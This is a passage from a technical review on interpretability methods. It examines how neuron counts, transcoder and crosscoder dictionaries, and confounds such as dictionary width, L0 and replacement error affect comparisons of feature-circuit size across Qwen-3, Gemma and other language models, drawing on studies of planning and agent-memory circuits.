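However, neuron counts still depend on the model's width. Qwen-3 1.7B has about 172,000 MLP neurons and the 14B model has about 696,000, so a circuit that used the same fraction of them would be about four times as big in the larger model. Neuron counts also fail the splitting test, because duplicating every neuron and halving the output weights leaves the model's function unchanged but doubles the number of neurons in its circuits. Training could produce similar redundancy in a larger model, so a researcher who wants to count distinct roles would still have to group the neurons.

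The count can also be too low if one polysemantic neuron contributes to two concepts on the same prompt, or too high if several combine to represent one. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, and no neuron dedicated to "red", when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features, each combining a few neurons, represented the colour more cleanly.

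How much neurons mix concepts may also depend on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons in ordinary models almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it contains many alternative MLPs called experts, neurons did so in 20.1% of cases. If larger models generally have more specialised neurons, a neuron is not the same unit of counting in a small model as in a large one.

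Counting neurons still requires the researcher to make choices. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and keep only the strongest at each token. Keeping fewer neurons makes the graph easier to read but brings back reconstruction error.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Neurons may be a more useful reference for grouping transcoder features. Across 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features matching a single neuron account for over half of all feature activations in late layers and a large share of the graph nodes there.

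Neuron-like features also seem to account for much of the transcoder's computation. For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored about the same, while the other features scored about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron-like features for arithmetic cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

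Dictionary width has less effect on features that match neurons than on other features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a matching feature in a dictionary of about 32,000 features. The share rose to 93% at about 256,000 features and stayed there at 1 million. In a public transcoder for the same model, a matched neuron typically had two features, usually one for each sign of its activation. If features that match the same neuron with the same sign were merged, the number of groups therefore couldn't keep growing with the dictionary.

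Such a rule would cover only part of a graph, because far fewer nodes match a neuron in early layers. The remaining features would still depend on width and training seed. In late layers of Gemma 3, neuron-like features account for 57.9% of activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model, so the rule could also merge more of the larger model's nodes and make its circuit look smaller by comparison.

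### One dictionary for two models

Instead of training a dictionary for each model, a researcher can train one dictionary on both. Such a dictionary, a kind of crosscoder, has one list of features but separate weights for each model:

$$z = f(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)$$

$$\hat{y}_A = D_A z \qquad \hat{y}_B = D_B z$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' activations on the same text, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are their decoders. A feature with sizeable vectors in both decoders is shared, while one with a vector near zero in $D_B$ belongs mainly to model A. When a shared feature splits, it splits in both models, so dictionary width is less likely to bias the comparison towards one of them.

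Joint training can hide the difference the researcher wants to measure. Suppose both models represent the same eight concepts at a token, the larger one represents four more, and TopK allows ten active features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, but a feature for one of the extra concepts reduces it only in the larger one. If all the concepts matter equally for reconstruction, training will favour the eight shared features and leave room for only two of the extra four. The other two go into the larger model's error nodes, so its feature count is too low.

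The researcher also has to align the models' tokens and layers, but a 28-layer model and a 40-layer model have no exact pairing of layers. If a concept appears at different relative depths in the two models, the dictionary may need separate features for it, which would make the models look more different than they are.

The encoder above uses both models' activations to decide whether a feature fires, so a feature could be active in the smaller model's attribution graph mainly because of what the larger model computed. Giving each model its own encoder would prevent this, but one model could then activate two features for the same concept where the other activates one. The shared list of features would still help the researcher find such cases, though they would have to decide whether each reflects a difference between the models or between their encoders.

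## What published comparisons across model sizes show

Few researchers have traced feature circuits for the same task at several model sizes, and those who have usually used ready-made dictionaries. Most don't report node counts, because they wanted to know what larger models do differently. Their results still show which comparisons remain valid when the dictionaries differ. Task accuracy can be compared because it doesn't depend on the dictionary, but the number of features with a certain role depends on it directly.

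### Planning in five Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen studied whether models plan ahead. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. Their main task uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 require "an".

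All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but "a" is the more common answer, so the "an" prompts are the real test:

| Models | "An" prompts answered correctly | Planning features active on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Some, rising with size | Many when correct, notably fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% | Many when correct, slightly fewer when wrong |

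The accuracy results would be the same with any dictionary or none, and a second task supports them. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is 1". The 8B and 14B models always chose "is", but smaller models mostly failed to. These smaller models could still do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, they gave the right number and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

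The feature counts are harder to interpret because they depend on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A program counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most. A feature for accountants would pass, but one for office jobs in general might not.

All the transcoders have the same width, so the expansion ratio falls from 160 in the 0.6B model to 32 in the 14B model. A relatively wide dictionary should have more features for individual words, which would raise the small models' counts. Those counts were still low, so this bias can't explain the trend.

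L0 could explain some of the difference in planning counts. At the layers that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, L0 was about three times as high in the 14B model as in the 1.7B model. If those layers are typical, the 14B model, which also has more layers, has about four times as many active features per token in total. Its planning count could then be about four times as high even if the same fraction of active features qualified in both models. Hanna and Ameisen don't report L0 or reconstruction error for any size, and they show the counts only in a chart.

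Comparing correct and wrong answers within one model avoids this problem because the dictionary is the same for both. The drop in planning features on wrong answers at 4B and 8B is better evidence than the difference between the 1.7B and 14B models. The dictionary could still contribute to the drop if it lacks features for rare words and the model also tends to get those words wrong. Hanna and Ameisen raise a similar possibility for the subtraction task, where they found more features for the numbers 1 to 3 than for higher numbers. They can't tell whether the model represents small numbers differently or the transcoders missed features for the higher numbers.

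They also measured how much of the influence between the prompt and the output passes through planning features. On "an" prompts, this share was higher when the model answered correctly. On "a" prompts, it was lower when the model answered correctly, but by a smaller margin, although about as many planning features were active. The share was never large, and replacement error makes it risky to compare between models.

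### What the interventions add

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features affect the answer by changing them in the model itself. They set the features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a" prompts. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't improve performance.

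These results depend less on the dictionary than the counts do, because they measure a change in the model's own output. They are good evidence that the 4B and 8B models already have part of the mechanism that works more reliably at 14B. The effect sizes are less comparable across models. Larger models improved slightly more when the researchers multiplied their planning features, but this could be because they had more of these features.

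Interventions can also reveal steps that the dictionary misses. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, much as English speakers say "two loaves of bread". Hanna and Ameisen used ten Chinese sentences, suppressing one sentence's planning features and activating another's. The success rate for switching to the other sentence's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%.

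They then repeated the test with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were about half as large, which shows that later MLPs produce part of the effect, even though many of the graphs had no feature for the specific measure word. A graph can hide such a step in an error node, but the intervention still detects its effect.

The evidence for longer planning is weaker. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme easier to produce. The program that found rhyme features also missed many of them, so the improvement with size could partly reflect how well the program worked on each dictionary.

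### Memory circuits and two kinds of transcoder

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four Qwen-3 models on the steps of mem0, an open-source system that lets a language model store facts between conversations. The model extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact (Manage), and answers a question from the stored facts (Read).

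For each step and model, they drew 200 attribution graphs of prompts the model had answered correctly. They used 70% of the graphs to find the ten features that recurred most often, then switched those features off on the remaining prompts. The causal gap is how much more this changed the probability of the model's answer than switching off ten random active features from the same layers did.

| Model | Transcoder variant | Write | Manage | Read |
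|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Low-L0 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | Standard | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | Standard | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | Low-L0 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

At 0.6B parameters, the Write and Read gaps are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the Manage gap is clear. Mao and colleagues conclude that, under mem0, small models develop circuits for deciding what to do with facts before circuits for handling the facts.

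The smallest and largest models have low-L0 transcoders and the middle two have standard ones, so some differences could come from the transcoders. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and, in response, measure how closely the replacement model's outputs match the original's on 50 prompts per step. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

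| Model | Variant | Same most likely token | Prompts matched out of 150 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Low-L0 | 98.7% | 148 | 0.0004 |
| 4B | Standard | 97.3% | 146 | 0.0026 |
| 8B | Standard | 97.3% | 146 | 0.0015 |
| 14B | Low-L0 | 98.7% | 148 | 0.0012 |

They argue that, with 98.7% agreement at 0.6B, a poor transcoder can't explain why they found no Write or Read circuit there. The standard transcoders agree on only two fewer prompts out of 150, but this small difference doesn't weaken their argument, which depends only on agreement being high.

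### Is high output match enough?

Mao and colleagues don't specify whether their replacement model included error terms. If it did, the scores don't measure how good the transcoders are, because even a useless transcoder would score close to 100%. The scores are far above those of 18L's largest dictionary without error terms, but the memory prompts may be easier than the deliberately uncertain prompts in the 18L test.

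Even a perfect match without error terms wouldn't make two dictionaries comparable. Suppose ten features in one dictionary produce the whole effect on an answer, and switching them off lowers the answer's probability by 0.60. In another dictionary, each feature splits into three equal copies that always fire together. The two dictionaries give identical outputs, but switching off ten of the 30 copies removes only a third of the effect. If the probability falls in proportion, the causal gap for ten nodes drops from 0.60 to 0.20, and the full effect requires three times as many nodes.

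The researchers' selection method could also favour the Manage step. They selected features that recur across prompts, and a choice between four actions can rely on the same features every time. The facts in the Write step differ from prompt to prompt, so if a wide dictionary splits the features for those facts by topic, few would recur often enough to make the top ten. This is plausible for the 0.6B model because of its high expansion ratio.

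The model must also do the Write step somehow, because it recovers the right facts 54% of the time. Mao and colleagues note that their method traces only MLPs, so attention could carry out part of this step. Error nodes and features outside the top ten could also contribute.

Two of their other results make it less likely that the dictionary explains everything. They found the same order in Gemma 3, where Manage had a gap of 0.27 at 1B and Write and Read had gaps of 0.06 and 0.05. The Gemma transcoders have only 16,384 features per layer, an expansion ratio of about 14 at 1B. They also tested A-MEM, a memory system whose Write step produces keywords and tags instead of sentences, and the same 0.6B Qwen-3 model had a sizeable Write gap with its prompts. The dictionary can therefore represent some of the relevant computation, and the late appearance of Write circuits seems specific to mem0's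 format.

### Changing the transcoder without changing the model

In a more informative check, Mao and colleagues analysed Gemma 3 4B twice, using transcoders of the same width but different L0. They took 30 features from each of the Write and Read steps and calculated overlap as the number of features the two steps share divided by the number found in either.

| Transcoder | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Write–Read overlap |
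|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower L0 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Higher L0 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Raising L0 without changing the model reduced the gaps by a sixth to a third and nearly halved the overlap. The main group of features shared by the Write and Read steps stayed at layer 31. Mao and colleagues conclude that the locations are stable but the numbers depend on the transcoder, and say they base their claims about model size only on the stable results.

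In Qwen-3, the Write gap rises from 0.224 at 8B to 0.351 at 14B, but the transcoder also changes from standard to low-L0. If that change scales the gap by the same ratio as in Gemma, a standard transcoder would give the 14B model a gap of roughly $0.351 \times 0.20/0.29 = 0.24$, almost the same as the 8B model's.

The same correction can't explain the missing Write circuit at 0.6B. A low-L0 transcoder should make the gap larger, but the gap was close to zero. The fall in the Manage gap at 14B also runs opposite to the expected effect. Both inferences assume that L0 affects Qwen-3 and Gemma similarly, which was not tested in these experiments.

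### Do larger models use more features?

One of Mao and colleagues' results comes close to a claim about circuit size. They switched off increasing numbers of recurrent Write features and measured the causal gap each time:

| Features switched off | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| 20 | 0.729 | 0.260 | 0.383 |
| 50 | 0.702 | 0.297 | 0.426 |
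| 100 | 0.721 | 0.358 | 0.410 |

The gap stops growing after about 20 features in the 4B model but is still growing at 100 features in the 8B model. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the Write computation over more features.

This explanation may be true, but differences between the dictionaries could produce the same pattern. The 4B and 8B transcoders are both standard and equally wide, but their reconstruction error and L0 may still differ. If the 8B features are more finely split, each accounts for less of the effect, so the curve rises more slowly.

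The models' confidence could matter too. If an intervention divides the odds of an answer by 7.4, a probability of 60% falls to 17%, but a probability of 95% falls only to 72%. The more confident model therefore shows a much smaller change in probability. Expressing the gaps in log-odds would avoid this effect.

The table also doesn't show that the missing features exist. At 8B, switching off 100 features has only about half the effect of switching off 20 at 4B. The remaining effect could come from further features, error nodes or attention. Switching off the MLPs' error terms as well would help separate these explanations.

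Mao and colleagues report a node count for only one model size. Their 8B graphs of the Write step averaged 2,100 features after pruning, out of a maximum of 4,096 that the program would consider, and the prompts averaged 53 tokens. Without corresponding counts for the other sizes, this figure can't be used for a comparison.

### Comparing kinds of feature

Ameisen and colleagues compared the addition features of 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku without counting them. They plotted each feature's activity over all the sums in their accuracy test. Some features respond to one of the two numbers, others to a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and others to properties of the sum. Both models have these three kinds of features, but 18L's are less precise.

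Finding the same families in both models is reasonably strong evidence because it doesn't depend on both dictionaries dividing each family equally finely. The difference in precision is weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because Haiku's larger dictionary could produce narrower features by splitting alone. But Haiku is also slightly more accurate on these sums, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. Comparing precision at several dictionary widths would help settle this.

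Hanna and Ameisen make a similar qualitative comparison, noting that circuits for questions requiring several reasoning steps look alike in Gemma-2-2B and in Claude, a much more capable model. This suggests that the models share a mechanism, but it doesn't show whether Claude uses more features to carry it out.

Even the share of features of a certain kind can be hard to compare across models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used SAE weights to find the output tokens that each feature promotes most. A feature passes their test if these tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. The average pass rate over all layers was 24.0% in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

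The dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B probably have different widths. The feature numbers that Liu and Deng show for Gemma-2-9B run up to 16,382, which is consistent with a dictionary of 16,384 features. If they used the SAEs from *Llama Scope* (2024) for Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama dictionary was at least twice as wide. The extra features could lower the pass rate if they respond to rare contexts, or raise it if they represent individual words.

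The thresholds, like width, make the models hard to compare. Liu and Deng set them separately for each model, at the median values for a layer two-thirds of the way through, so half of that layer's features meet each threshold in every model. The average pass rate therefore mostly shows how a model's other layers compare with this one, and a lower rate in Llama doesn't mean its features are less meaningful overall.

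In the Gemma models, the pass rate is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama, it rises across the layers from almost zero to over 50%. Liu and Deng connect this difference to the fact that Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama has a separate set for each. Llama's early features do match individual tokens, but on the input side.

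The comparison between the two Gemma sizes also depends on the choice of threshold. Moving the thresholds by five percentiles changes the models' pass rates by three to four percentage points, about twice the 1.6-point difference between them. When the test uses input tokens, the 2B model has the higher pass rate with loose thresholds, but the 9B model has the higher rate with strict ones. The patterns across layers are much more stable. For output tokens, the rank correlation with the original pattern stays above 0.95 over a wide range of thresholds.

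### Partial controls

Other studies control for some differences between dictionaries but don't count circuit nodes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written descriptions of features still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. It uses SAEs with 16,384 features per layer and an L0 of 10 to 20 for the 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. The main pattern was the same at all three sizes, and it also held when the researchers varied width and L0 separately on the 27B model.

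A circuit study could use the same design. If changing the dictionary on one model changes the node count less than switching models does, the dictionary is a less likely explanation for the difference between models. But the original test concerned feature descriptions, so its reassuring result doesn't carry over to node counts.

Mazur and colleagues applied the same circuit-tracing settings to three image generators. In all three, influence moved from features for the text prompt to features for the image as generation progressed, but in SD3.5-medium this shift was only half complete at a noise level of about 0.25. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size, as in Mao and colleagues' transcoder test, although the image generators also differ in architecture.

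Draye and colleagues report similar graph scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with cross-layer transcoders, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for the two models together. Separate scores for each model could make the two useful for comparing circuit sizes at equal replacement error. But Draye and colleagues were testing their software and don't report how many nodes the graphs contain.

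None of these studies reports node counts at several model sizes while controlling for both dictionary width and replacement error. Shabalin and Piotrowski's Gemma 3 graphs come closest to controlling for dictionary width, but their replacement scores fall as the models get larger.
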